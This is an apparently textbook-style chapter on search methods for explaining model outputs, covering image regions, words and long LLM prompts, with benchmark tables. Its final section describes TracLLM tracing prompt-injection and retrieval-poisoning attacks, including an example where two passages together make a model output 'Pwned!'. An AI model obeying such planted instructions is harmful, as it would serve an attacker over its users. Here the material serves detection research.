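Searching over sets of regions avoids this restriction. The usual goal is to find a small set that restores the model's output when all other regions are missing. For the four regions of the bicycle image, an exhaustive search can try all 16 sets. The two smallest sets that score 0.9 are {frame, wheel A} and {frame, wheel B}.

With more regions, exhaustive search can start with single regions, then try all pairs, all sets of three, and so on until one set scores high enough. A 7 by 7 grid has a manageable 1,176 pairs and 18,424 sets of three. It also has 1.9 million sets of five, which would take about half an hour to test at a thousand model calls a second, and 8.2 billion sets of ten, which would take 95 days. Exhaustive search is therefore practical only when a set of very few regions scores high enough.

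Greedy search adds the best region at each step and never removes one. On the bicycle, it first scores each region alone and picks the frame, C, which scores highest at 0.3. It then adds each of the others to C in turn. Either wheel raises the score to 0.9, while the wall, D, leaves it at 0.3. Greedy search has found a smallest sufficient set after scoring seven sets.

It can fail when regions are useful only in combination. Suppose another classifier is given an image with just three regions, a wheel (A), the frame (C) and a wall (D). Bicycles often lean against walls, and the classifier has learned this association, so the wall alone slightly raises the score.

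| Regions kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none, A alone or C alone | 0.1 |
| D alone, D with A, or D with C | 0.2 |
| A and C, with or without D | 0.9 |

Greedy search picks D first because that region has the highest score on its own. Adding either A or C then leaves the score at 0.2, so the search picks one of them arbitrarily and reaches 0.9 only with all three regions. Exhaustive search finds that A and C are enough to reach 0.9. The insertion score is 0.35 for the greedy order and 0.50 for the order A, C, D.

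Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several sets at each step instead of one. With a beam width of two, it would keep D and one of the other regions after the first step, extend both, and find A and C together. But if a second misleading region also scored 0.2 alone, the two misleading regions would fill the beam and the search would miss the pair again. A beam of width w takes roughly w times as many model calls as greedy search.

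Beam search can also find several sets of regions that each support the same classification, as Shitole and colleagues (2021) showed in *One Explanation Is Not Enough*. Their structured attention graphs show how the classifier's confidence changes across combinations of regions. For the bicycle, such a graph could show that the frame supports the classification only together with a wheel, and that either wheel is enough. A ranking such as C, A, B, D doesn't show that the wheels are interchangeable.

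### Scoring a set from both sides

Restoring the output isn't always enough to separate relevant regions from irrelevant ones. Once greedy search has picked the bicycle's frame and wheel A, the score is 0.9. Adding either the other wheel or the wall leaves the score unchanged, so the search can't use it to choose between them.

Ruoyu Chen and colleagues used a score that handles this case in LIMA, a greedy search for image classifiers, in 2024. In 2025 they extended the approach to object detectors as Visual Precision Search. Both methods reward a set for restoring the output when it is kept and for destroying the output when it is removed:

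F(S) = v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S).

The first term is the output when only S remains, and the other two together give the comprehensiveness of S. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIMA and Visual Precision Search gave better attributions with this score than with v(S) alone. On the bicycle, the best choices at each step are as follows.

| Set | Output with only this set | Output without this set | F |
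|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C and A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| C, A and B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| C, A and D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

At the third step, removing the second wheel now lowers the output more than removing the wall. Removing both wheels and the frame leaves an output of 0.1, while keeping one wheel leaves 0.2. The greedy order is C, A, B, D, the same as the Shapley ranking.

The two-sided score also fixes the three-region failure. Removing either A or C from that image lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so each scores 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.8. Removing D changes nothing, so D scores only 0.2, and the search picks A and C first.

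However, the problem can return when the image contains redundant evidence. If there is a second complete bicycle, and one is enough for recognition, removing one part of either bicycle no longer lowers the output. Each part then scores 0.1 and the wall scores 0.2, so the search again starts with the wall.

The two-sided score takes two model calls for every set, one with the set kept and one with it removed. This doubles the number of calls needed for a complete greedy ranking of n regions to n(n + 1), which is 2,450 for a 7 by 7 grid and 10,100 for 100 regions.

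### Why greedy search has no general guarantee

Papers on greedy attribution often justify the method by analogy with submodular functions. A score is submodular if adding a region to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. If the score also never falls as regions are added, greedy search is guaranteed to find k regions whose gain over the empty set is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with k regions.

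The model's output on the bicycle image isn't submodular, because the frame adds 0.2 to an empty image and 0.7 to an image with a wheel. Gu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the two-sided score can't be submodular either, except in a trivial case. The proof uses the fact that F(S) and F(N without S) always add up to 2v(N), so a region adds as much to the score when it joins the empty set as when it joins last. In the bicycle example, wheel A adds 0.1 in both positions.

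If a region's gain could only shrink as the set grew, but had to be the same at the beginning and the end, it would be constant throughout. Each region would then have a fixed value, and one could sort the regions instead of searching. Wheel A's gain of 0.6 when added right after the frame shows that real evidence doesn't behave this way.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues also plotted the output of two detection models during a greedy search on one image. Submodularity implies that each step gains no more than the one before. Grounding DINO roughly followed this pattern. With Florence-2, later steps tended to gain more than earlier ones, which suggests that the image regions were most useful in combination.

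They replace submodularity with the assumption that the regions belong to a limited number of blocks, each representing one meaningful piece of evidence. The first region from a block raises the score substantially, and further regions from the same block add little. The blocks themselves have diminishing returns. They also assume that the search always keeps at least one candidate from every unused block, and that F stays within linear bounds of the output v. Under these assumptions, they prove that their faster search can come close to the 63% guarantee and that the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of regions.

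However, the block assumption conflicts with the property their proof relies on. In a block of two regions, either region should produce a large gain if it joins first and a very small one if it joins last, but the two-sided score always makes those gains equal. The assumption can therefore hold exactly only if every block contains a single region. There are then as many blocks as regions, so the linear bound on computation no longer follows, and the case for the faster search rests on its measured results.

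### How PhaseWin saves model calls

PhaseWin, from June 2026, saves calls by not rescoring every remaining region after each choice. It works in phases.

1. Score every remaining region with the current set. Add the one with the largest gain, and use that gain as a reference.
2. Sort the other regions by comparing their gains with two fixed fractions of the reference. Regions above the higher threshold become candidates, those below the lower one are dropped, and the rest wait for the next phase.
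3. Put the candidates with the largest gains in a window, 16 regions wide in most of the experiments.
4. Rescore only selected candidates in the window, since their gains may have changed. Add a candidate or postpone it, and refill the window from the queue.
5. End the phase when a rescored gain is too small compared with the reference, then start again with the regions that are waiting.

Suppose the thresholds are 50% and 5% of the reference. In the bicycle image, the first scan gives gains of 0.9 for the frame, 0.1 for each wheel and 0 for the wall. PhaseWin picks the frame, keeps the wheels for the next phase and drops the wall. With the frame in place, adding either wheel gives a gain of 0.6, so PhaseWin picks wheel A and makes wheel B a candidate. When it rescores wheel B, the gain has fallen to 0.1 and the phase ends.

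The lower threshold is risky. If it were set at 20% of the reference, or 0.18, PhaseWin would drop both wheels before the frame had made them useful. Gu, Zhang and colleagues set it very low in practice, so the method rarely drops anything and most of the savings have to come from rescoring fewer regions.

### How well greedy search and PhaseWin perform

For their main comparison, Gu, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images that CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, had classified correctly. They divided each image into nominally 50 SLIC superpixels. RISE, which averages outputs over random masks, and HSIC, which measures statistical dependence, produced pixel-level heatmaps, and the researchers then combined the pixel scores within each superpixel. They also report μ-fidelity, the correlation between the total attribution of random parts of an image and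 the drop in output when those parts are removed.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μ-fidelity (higher is better) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 | not comparable |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.160 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 | 872 |

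Greedy search had much better insertion and deletion scores than HSIC for a similar number of calls. PhaseWin kept 97% of greedy search's insertion score with half the calls. (A full 50 regions would have required 2,550 calls for greedy search, so the average of 1,736 suggests that SLIC usually produced about 41.)

Plain gradients scored higher than greedy search on μ-fidelity, 0.188 to 0.174, despite much worse insertion and deletion scores. Greedy search picks regions to maximise almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure, which partly explains its lead on those two scores. μ-fidelity depends on the size of each attribution as well as the ranking, and a search only produces a ranking. But on CLIP RN101, a convolutional version of CLIP, greedy search had the slightly higher μ-fidelity, 0.210 to 0.208.

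Gu, Zhang and colleagues also used 2,000 misclassified images per network and searched for the regions that best support the true label. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the insertion score was 0.483 for greedy search, 0.429 for PhaseWin and 0.199 for RISE. At the best point in its ranking, greedy search raised the probability of the true label to 0.743 on average. Such results can help with debugging because they show that part of the image would have led to the right answer. But they don't show that the network used those regions when given the whole image. A search over more than a thousand masks may also find unusual combinations that happen to score well.

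The savings were larger for object detection with Grounding DINO. In a test of cost alone, going from 50 to 100 regions raised PhaseWin's average from 537 calls to 1,193, while greedy search rose from 2,549 to 10,100. However, a user can also save calls by drawing fewer regions. These are the results for correctly detected objects in the COCO image collection:

| Method | Regions | Insertion | Model calls |
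|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100 | 0.546 | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin | 100 | 0.514 | 2,853 |
| Greedy search | 50 | 0.520 | 2,549 |
| PhaseWin | 50 | 0.479 | 537 |

Greedy search with 50 regions did slightly better than PhaseWin with 100 and used fewer calls. PhaseWin is most useful when the budget is too small for greedy search even with coarse regions, or when the user needs fine regions.

The paper's largest reported reduction in model calls for detection, 29-fold, comes from comparing PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100. When both methods use the same number of regions, the largest reduction in those comparisons is 6.7-fold. The reduction also depends on the model. With Florence-2 on COCO, PhaseWin needed 2,184 calls instead of 2,548, only 14% fewer. Because Florence-2's regions contribute more in combination, their early gains may poorly predict their later ones.

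PhaseWin's losses to greedy search were concentrated in a minority of images. Across 27,000 comparisons on three classifiers, greedy search's insertion score averaged 4.1 points higher on a 100-point scale. Its lead exceeded 10 points in 13.1% of comparisons, which accounted for 53.7% of its total advantage. Without these comparisons, the average gap was within 2 points, but excluding only greedy search's largest wins is bound to shrink the gap.

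Gu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to how the image was divided. In the three worst cases, fine superpixels had split the evidence into small, noisy fragments, and each fragment's value changed greatly as others were added. Greedy search recovered because it rescored everything at each step. A coarser division largely closed the gap in all three cases. Someone explaining a single image can't directly tell whether it is a difficult case, so rerunning PhaseWin with fewer regions is a sensible check.

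### Searching for a whole set at once

Even a perfect ranking can't always give the best set of every size. In the three-region example, the best single region is D, but the best pair is A and C. A ranking that puts D first can't also have A and C as its top two. If the user only needs a short list of regions, it makes more sense to search directly for the best set of that size.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does this, TRACE, and a second method, CoPAIR, that finds a good starting set for a full ranking. CoPAIR came from the analysis of PhaseWin's worst cases. It joins neighbouring regions into larger groups, for example 64 regions into 16, and scores each group alone. It then tries every pair among the best groups, so it can find two groups that are useful only together.

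CoPAIR starts from the best pair of groups, unless the pair scores less than 0.05 higher than a single group, in which case it starts from the single group. It greedily ranks the small regions inside the chosen groups, keeps just enough of them to reach 80% of the groups' score, and releases the rest. Greedy search or PhaseWin then completes the ranking. The large groups make the early search more stable, but they can include background along with the object.

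TRACE works directly with the small regions. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64, and TRACE samples only 160 of them using the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts random sampling towards promising choices.

1. Give every region the same weight.
2. Draw 32 masks that each keep exactly k regions, favouring regions with higher weights.
3. Run the model on each mask and select the seven with the highest output.
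4. Raise the weights of regions that appear often in those seven masks and lower the weights of the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, then return the best mask from any round.

With the paper's settings, a region that appears in five of the seven best masks in the first round becomes about six times as likely to be drawn first as a region that appears in one, and about 60 times as likely as a region that appears in none. Regions that are useful together tend to appear in the same high-scoring masks, so their weights rise together even if each has little effect alone.

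Because the sample is small, chance affects which regions TRACE chooses. Even if all regions were equally useful, about 25 of the 64 would be missing from the seven best masks in the first round, and TRACE would rarely draw them afterwards. Gu, Wang and colleagues say the variation between runs is small in practice, but in their results the chosen regions can change considerably with k. On average, the mask for k = 8 shared only 46% of its regions with the top eight from the mask for k = 10. A TRACE mask is best understood as one set of regions that works, since other sets may work as well.

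Starting greedy search from a set chosen by TRACE raised the insertion score on correctly classified images from 0.843 to 0.868 for CLIP ViT-L/14, with slightly fewer model calls in total. The improvement depended on the quality of the starting set. In a test on 100 images, greedy search scored 0.839 by itself, about 0.826 from random starting sets, 0.865 from CoPAIR's sets and 0.872 from TRACE's.

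The gains were less consistent on two other networks.

| Network | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion − deletion | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy search | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.622 | 4,080 |
| CLIP RN101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.629 | 3,390 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.613 | 3,580 |
| ResNet-101 | Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.711 | 4,080 |
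| ResNet-101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 3,650 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.706 | 3,730 |

Three of the four new combinations improved insertion, but all four made deletion worse. Only CoPAIR on CLIP RN101 beat greedy search on the difference between the insertion and deletion scores. A likely reason is that both methods choose their starting sets only by how well they restore the output, without checking what happens when the set is removed. TRACE did improve the difference on the 100 CLIP ViT-L/14 images, from 0.731 to 0.752.

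### Correcting hallucinated answers

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes report objects that aren't there. The POPE benchmark tests for this with yes-or-no questions, and RePOPE is a version with corrected labels. Gu, Wang and colleagues took RePOPE questions that two such models had answered wrongly and looked for a set of image regions that would lead the model to the right answer if it saw only those regions.

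TRACE and CoPAIR each had one attempt, and TRACE used a mask of ten regions. Methods that rank all the regions could try the top region, then the top two, and so on, and counted as successful if any of these sets corrected the answer. LLaVA-CAM, one of the ranking methods, uses the model's internal activations, and IGOS++ optimises a mask with gradients.

| Method | Attempts | Qwen2.5-VL-3B corrected | LLaVA-v1.5-7B corrected | Model calls |
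|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | whole ranking | 69.6% | 68.3% | not comparable |
| IGOS++ | whole ranking | 72.6% | 70.3% | not comparable |
| CoPAIR | one mask | 84.4% | 82.7% | 142 (Qwen) |
| TRACE | one mask | 94.4% | 96.0% | about 165 |
| PhaseWin | whole ranking | 99.6% | 99.0% | 2,061 and 1,708 |
| Greedy search | whole ranking | 99.3% | 99.3% | 4,092 and 4,241 |

TRACE corrected almost as many answers as greedy search while using about a twenty-fifth as many calls. It used only one mask, whereas the ranking methods were allowed up to 64 attempts.

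These corrections diagnose errors after the fact, because the search maximises the probability of the correct answer, which the user must already know. The results also include no comparison with random masks. If a model wrongly answers that an image contains a dog, hiding most of the image might be enough to change the answer to "no", whichever regions remain. A fairly high success rate could therefore reflect how much of the image is hidden more than which regions the search picked.

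Starting a full ranking from TRACE's set made little difference on POPE. Greedy search's insertion score rose from 0.931 to 0.935 on Qwen and from 0.915 to 0.917 on LLaVA. On RePOPE, the score fell from 0.806 to 0.805 on Qwen and rose from 0.768 to 0.786 on LLaVA. For these models, TRACE's main advantage is finding one useful set with little computation.

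## Searching words systematically

A search over words can find the k words that leave the model's confidence highest when only they are kept, which gives the best possible sufficiency score. It can also find the k words whose removal lowers the confidence most, which gives the best comprehensiveness score. These two searches can select different words. If a review calls a film "superb" twice, keeping one "superb" may preserve the prediction, but only removing both would change it.

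### Trying every set of words

Exhaustive search is as limited for words as for image regions. A ten-word text has 252 sets of five words, which is manageable. A 24-word text has 2.7 million sets of twelve, which would take 45 minutes at a thousand model calls a second. A 120-word passage has about 10¹⁶ sets of twelve, which would take more than 300,000 years at the same rate. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) puts the practical limit at about ten tokens.

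Greedy search takes far less computation, but it fails even on "not a bad film". With the invented scores used earlier, the score for "positive" is 0.5 when only "a" or only "film" is kept, 0.4 when only "not" is kept, and 0.1 when only "bad" is kept. A greedy search for two words therefore picks "a" and "film", which together still score 0.5, and misses "not" and "bad", which together score 0.8.

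### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for rules such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". It tests a rule by replacing the other words in the text with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. A rule's precision is how often the model repeats its original prediction on altered texts that contain the rule's words. Its coverage is the share of all altered texts that contain those words.

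1. Start with an empty rule.
2. Form candidate rules by adding one word from the text.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision from altered texts.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and extend each by another word.
5. Among the rules that reach 95% precision with high confidence, return the one with the widest coverage.

Step 3 treats finding the best candidate as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in few plays. Each candidate is a machine, and each model call is a play. The method keeps sampling the candidate that looks best and its strongest alternative until it can tell which is better, so it uses few calls on poor candidates.

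Suppose the sampling replaces each word outside the rule half the time, the new words have no effect, and the model predicts "positive" when the score is above 0.5. On "not a bad film", the rule "film" has a precision of 25%, because "not" and "bad" both remain in a quarter of the altered texts. The rules "not" and "bad" each have a precision of 50%, and the rule containing both words has a precision of 100%. Greedy search missed this pair, but Anchors finds it because it tests "not" in texts that often still contain "bad".

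Anchors can also show that a model ignores most of its input. One model that answers questions about images gave the answer "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict how models would behave on new inputs. For questions about one image, 93.0% of the students' predictions were correct after they saw an anchor, compared with 57.5% after they saw a LIME explanation. However, they felt confident enough to make a prediction for only 31.9% of the questions with an anchor, compared with 71.5% with LIME.

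When a prediction is close to changing, almost any altered word can flip it, so the anchor may have to include most of the text. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that an anchor can also omit a word that occurs too many times in the text. This is probably because some copies remain after the random replacements even when the anchor doesn't keep them fixed. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the widest coverage, since short anchors tend to apply more widely. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

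### Using gradients or LIME to guide the search

Hase and colleagues introduced four other searches, two of which use gradients and therefore need access to the model's internals. Gradient search gives each token an adjustable number that sets its chance of being kept. It draws a mask, runs the model and uses the gradient to adjust the numbers. Taylor search starts from a random mask and uses the gradient to predict which swap of a kept token for a removed one would help most. This assumes that the effects of small changes in the mask extrapolate to whole words, which isn't always true.

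Ordered search uses a quarter of its model calls to compute LIME attributions, then tests masks in descending order of total attribution. If four words have attributions of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and each mask keeps two, it tests the first and second words together, then the first and third, then the second and third. This works well if LIME is roughly right. But if two words matter only in combination and LIME gives both a low attribution, the search may run out of calls before it tests them together.

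### Parallel local search

Parallel local search uses only the model's outputs. With the usual budget of 1,000 calls, it works as follows.

1. Draw ten random masks that each keep exactly k tokens, and score them. Each one starts a separate run.
2. In each run, propose a new mask by swapping one kept token for one removed token. If any run has already tested that mask, keep swapping until the result is new.
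3. Score the new mask and move to it only if it beats the run's current mask.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each run has used 100 calls, then return the best mask from any run.

The ten starting points matter because a single run can get stuck. On "not a bad film", a run that starts with "a" and "film" scores 0.5, and swapping either word for another lowers the score to 0.4 or 0.1. A run that starts with "not" and "film" can reach "not" and "bad" in one swap. With only six possible pairs, the stuck run would eventually find "not" and "bad" too, because step 2 moves past masks it has already tested. But in a 120-token passage with 12 tokens kept, each mask has 1,296 possible one-token swaps, so a run with 100 calls can't test them all.

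### How the searches compared

In their 2021 experiments, Hase and colleagues used BERT classifiers on six datasets, with ten random seeds per dataset. They explained predictions for 500 test texts from each dataset, typically allowing 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They averaged the results over explanations containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. On tasks with a separate question or claim, they masked only the accompanying document.

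The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 11 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 24 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 120 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 279 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
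| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 315 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 482 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which draws masks of the right size and returns the best one. It led by 17 points on BoolQ but only 0.6 on SNLI. On SST-2, where Hase and colleagues used the 500 shortest test texts, exhaustive search scored 56.29, parallel local search 56.28 and random search 56.11, so even random search came close to the best possible score.

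Random search does well on short texts because there are few masks to choose from. Keeping 5% of a 24-token text means keeping two tokens, and there are only 276 such pairs. A thousand random draws will test nearly all of them. Keeping three tokens allows 2,024 sets, and a thousand draws can still cover a large share of them.

Longer texts can spread or repeat their evidence over more words, which makes good masks rarer. A random mask that removes 20% of a 120-token passage has about a 1 in 140 chance of removing three particular tokens, but only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of removing six. Parallel local search can remove the six one at a time, provided each removal lowers the model's confidence a little.

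The other searches mostly did worse than random search. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 51.6 for ordered search, 46.3 for Taylor search, 30.0 for gradient search and 29.9 for Anchors. The test put Anchors at a disadvantage because it looks for rules that still hold when other words change and doesn't try to maximise comprehensiveness.

The comparison also gave the search methods an advantage over LIME. LIME computes one ranking and cuts it at four lengths, so it used about 1,000 calls for all four, while each search used 1,000 calls per length. The paper's supplement reports a fairer test that gave each search 250 calls per length. In 24 comparisons across both scores, six datasets and two kinds of model, the search methods did significantly better than LIME in 15, and LIME did better in 8.

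LIME's advantage was in comprehensiveness on long texts. On FEVER it scored 33.9, compared with 29.1 for random search and 25.8 for parallel local search. Parallel local search divided 250 calls among ten runs, and 25 calls per run were probably too few to improve a long mask much. Hase and colleagues suggest LIME when the compute budget is small, the user wants explanations of several lengths, and comprehensiveness is the goal.

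Like greedy search on images, these searches have an advantage in evaluation because they optimise the score used to judge them. De Cao and colleagues (2020) objected to a related kind of search with the example of a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", so a search for the smallest sufficient set returns one digit even though the model counted them all. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault is in the goal given to the search. Finding every digit the model used would require defining "used" and then searching under that definition.

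### How masking lets the random seed affect explanations

Hase and colleagues reject the usual argument against out-of-distribution inputs for a single trained model. The argument is that confidence may fall more because the input is strange than because words are missing. They reply that the change in tokens clearly caused the change in output. Training on masked texts might change the response, but it would also produce a different model.

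They argue instead that readers misinterpret the explanation, expecting it to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike anything in that data, the output also depends on the random seed and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies built in by its design and training settings.

Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. Two versions trained on the same data with different seeds might both give "good" a score of 0.9 but give the mask token 0.3 and 0.7. The attribution for "good" would then be 0.6 in one version and 0.2 in the other. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same problem, since they also use the model's output on masked text.

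### Comparing replacement values for text

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove tokens, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of SNLI and SST-2. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much the classifiers' accuracy dropped. Since every method removed the same amount of text, they took a larger drop as a sign that the method produced stranger inputs.

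| Replacement | What happens to the removed tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | They stay in place, but the model ignores them |
| Mask token | A special token takes their place |
| Deletion | The text becomes shorter |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace their internal representation |
| Marginalisation | A language model fills the gaps, and the outputs are combined over several fills |

The attention mask and the mask token did best. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. With RoBERTa on the same dataset, it was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with the attention mask. The mask token has an advantage here because both models learned to fill in mask tokens before they were trained as classifiers. The result may therefore not carry over to chatbots, which usually learn by predicting the next token.

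Accuracy with marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method, even though marginalisation is supposed to produce realistic text. This doesn't prove that the input was unusual for the model, because replacing "bad" with "good" also lowers accuracy by giving a natural review with the opposite verdict. Hase and colleagues also took the majority prediction over ten random masks per text for the other methods, which tends to raise accuracy, but used only one mask for marginalisation because it was so slow. The result is therefore weak evidence against generated fills.

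### Training on masked text

Their remedy is to include masked text in the training data. For each example in a batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same correct label. The label is useful even when the decisive words are missing, because over many examples the model learns how likely each answer is given the remaining words.

This training reduced the accuracy lost to masking by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacements tested. (Marginalisation was too slow to include.) Accuracy on complete texts fell by about 0.7 points on average. However, the explanation scores often became much worse:

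| Score | Method | Standard model | Trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ comprehensiveness (higher is better) | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| | Parallel local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| SNLI sufficiency (lower is better) | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| | Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 |

According to Hase and colleagues, the standard models' scores look better because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find masks that push the confidence towards 0 or 1. They consider the retrained models' lower scores more meaningful. On BoolQ, random search beat LIME on the standard models but lost to it on the retrained ones. Parallel local search still led on BoolQ after retraining, but LIME overtook it on MultiRC by 28.6 to 27.0.

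Even when retraining is possible, it uses random masks, while a search looks for unusual ones, so the masks the search finds can still differ from those in training. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that retraining eliminates the influence of the seed and prior.

Training on masked text doesn't help explain a model that the user can't retrain, because a copy trained this way is another model and may use different evidence. The user can still choose the replacement that disturbs the original model least, then repeat the explanation with another replacement to see whether the important words change. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for models without the extra training. A commercial service may offer neither, which leaves deletion or a visible placeholder. Agreement between replacements is reassuring, but it can't remove the influence of the random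 seed used in training, since all the tests use the same trained model.

### Bandits for long prompts

A prompt to a language model can be far longer than BERT's 512-token limit, and each call takes more compute. Recent methods therefore usually search over sentences or passages and use early results to choose later masks. CAMAB, by Pan and colleagues, does this with a multi-armed bandit whose arms are the context's sentences. It assumes that each sentence adds a fixed amount to the average log-probability of the original answer.

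1. Begin with an estimate of 0 for every sentence's weight and a variance of 1 to represent the uncertainty.
2. Draw a possible weight for each sentence from the current estimates.
3. Keep the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, remove the others and run the model.
4. Update the estimates using the answer's log-probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then use the estimated weights as attributions.

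The first mask keeps each sentence with a probability of 0.5, as ContextCite's random masks do. Later masks depend on the results. If a sentence's estimated weight reaches 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the drawn weight is positive 99% of the time, so nearly every mask keeps that sentence. A sentence with an estimate of 0 still has an even chance of being kept. The method therefore tests the uncertain sentences mainly alongside those that look useful.

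Pan and colleagues tested budgets of 20 to 100 calls. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Each value is the drop in the answer's average log-probability after removing the three highest-ranked sentences, so larger values are better.

| Model calls | Bandit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
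| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

The bandit's advantage was large at 20 calls and had disappeared by 100. At 40 calls, ContextCite scored 0.591, though it fitted a different output number from the other two methods. On news summaries, the bandit scored 0.840 at 40 calls and KernelSHAP scored 0.843. Pan and colleagues suggest that the task is easier with news articles because key information appears in predictable positions.

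They also compared the rankings with the sentences people had marked as supporting facts in 200 HotpotQA questions. The bandit's top sentence was one of these 78% of the time, compared with 68% for KernelSHAP and 5.5% for random scores. This agreement is useful for finding a source, but the model may have used other sentences.

Concentrating on promising sentences can hide redundancy. If two sentences give a person's birthplace and both look useful early, later masks will rarely remove both. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can settle on a poor solution, and that methods with broader sampling may do better when many model calls are available.

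They suggest that the uncertainty estimates also reveal interactions, and give an example in which the weights of two related sentences have a correlation of 0.18. But the formula for these correlations depends only on which sentences appeared together in the masks. The model's outputs affect the correlations only indirectly, by influencing which masks come next. A correlation could therefore reflect the sampling history as much as an interaction in the model.

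### Narrowing down a long prompt

Discarding large blocks of text early also saves calls. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly halves the context to find the K passages that contributed most to an answer.

1. Divide the context into halves, then quarters and so on, until there are more than K groups.
2. Score the groups, for example by estimating their Shapley values.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
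4. Split each remaining group in two, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the K best groups are single passages.

For 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and scores about 58 groups over six rounds. Estimating Shapley values from one random order takes roughly one call per group, so each order requires about 58 calls, compared with 200 for scoring every passage directly. As with *AttriBoT*, the later calls also process less text.

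This is a more gradual version of the coarse-to-fine division used for sentences and words. By using Shapley scores, it can find passages that matter only together, even when they fall in different groups. In one example, one passage gives Bob's favourite phrase as "Pwned!" and another instructs the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither passage produces "Pwned!" alone, but each has a large effect when the other is present. Averaging all the increases can dilute such effects, so Wang and colleagues average only the largest, such as the top 20%. The resulting scores are no longer Shapley values.

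They tested the method on attacks where they knew which passages were responsible. In the first experiment, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents of more than 10,000 words, which they divided into 100-word passages. In the second, they planted false texts among the 50 that a system had retrieved to answer a question. For one dataset from each experiment, the table gives the precision, which is the share of reported passages that were malicious, and the time per explanation.

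| Method | Inserted instructions (MuSiQue): precision | Seconds | False texts (NQ): precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite with 500 masks | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

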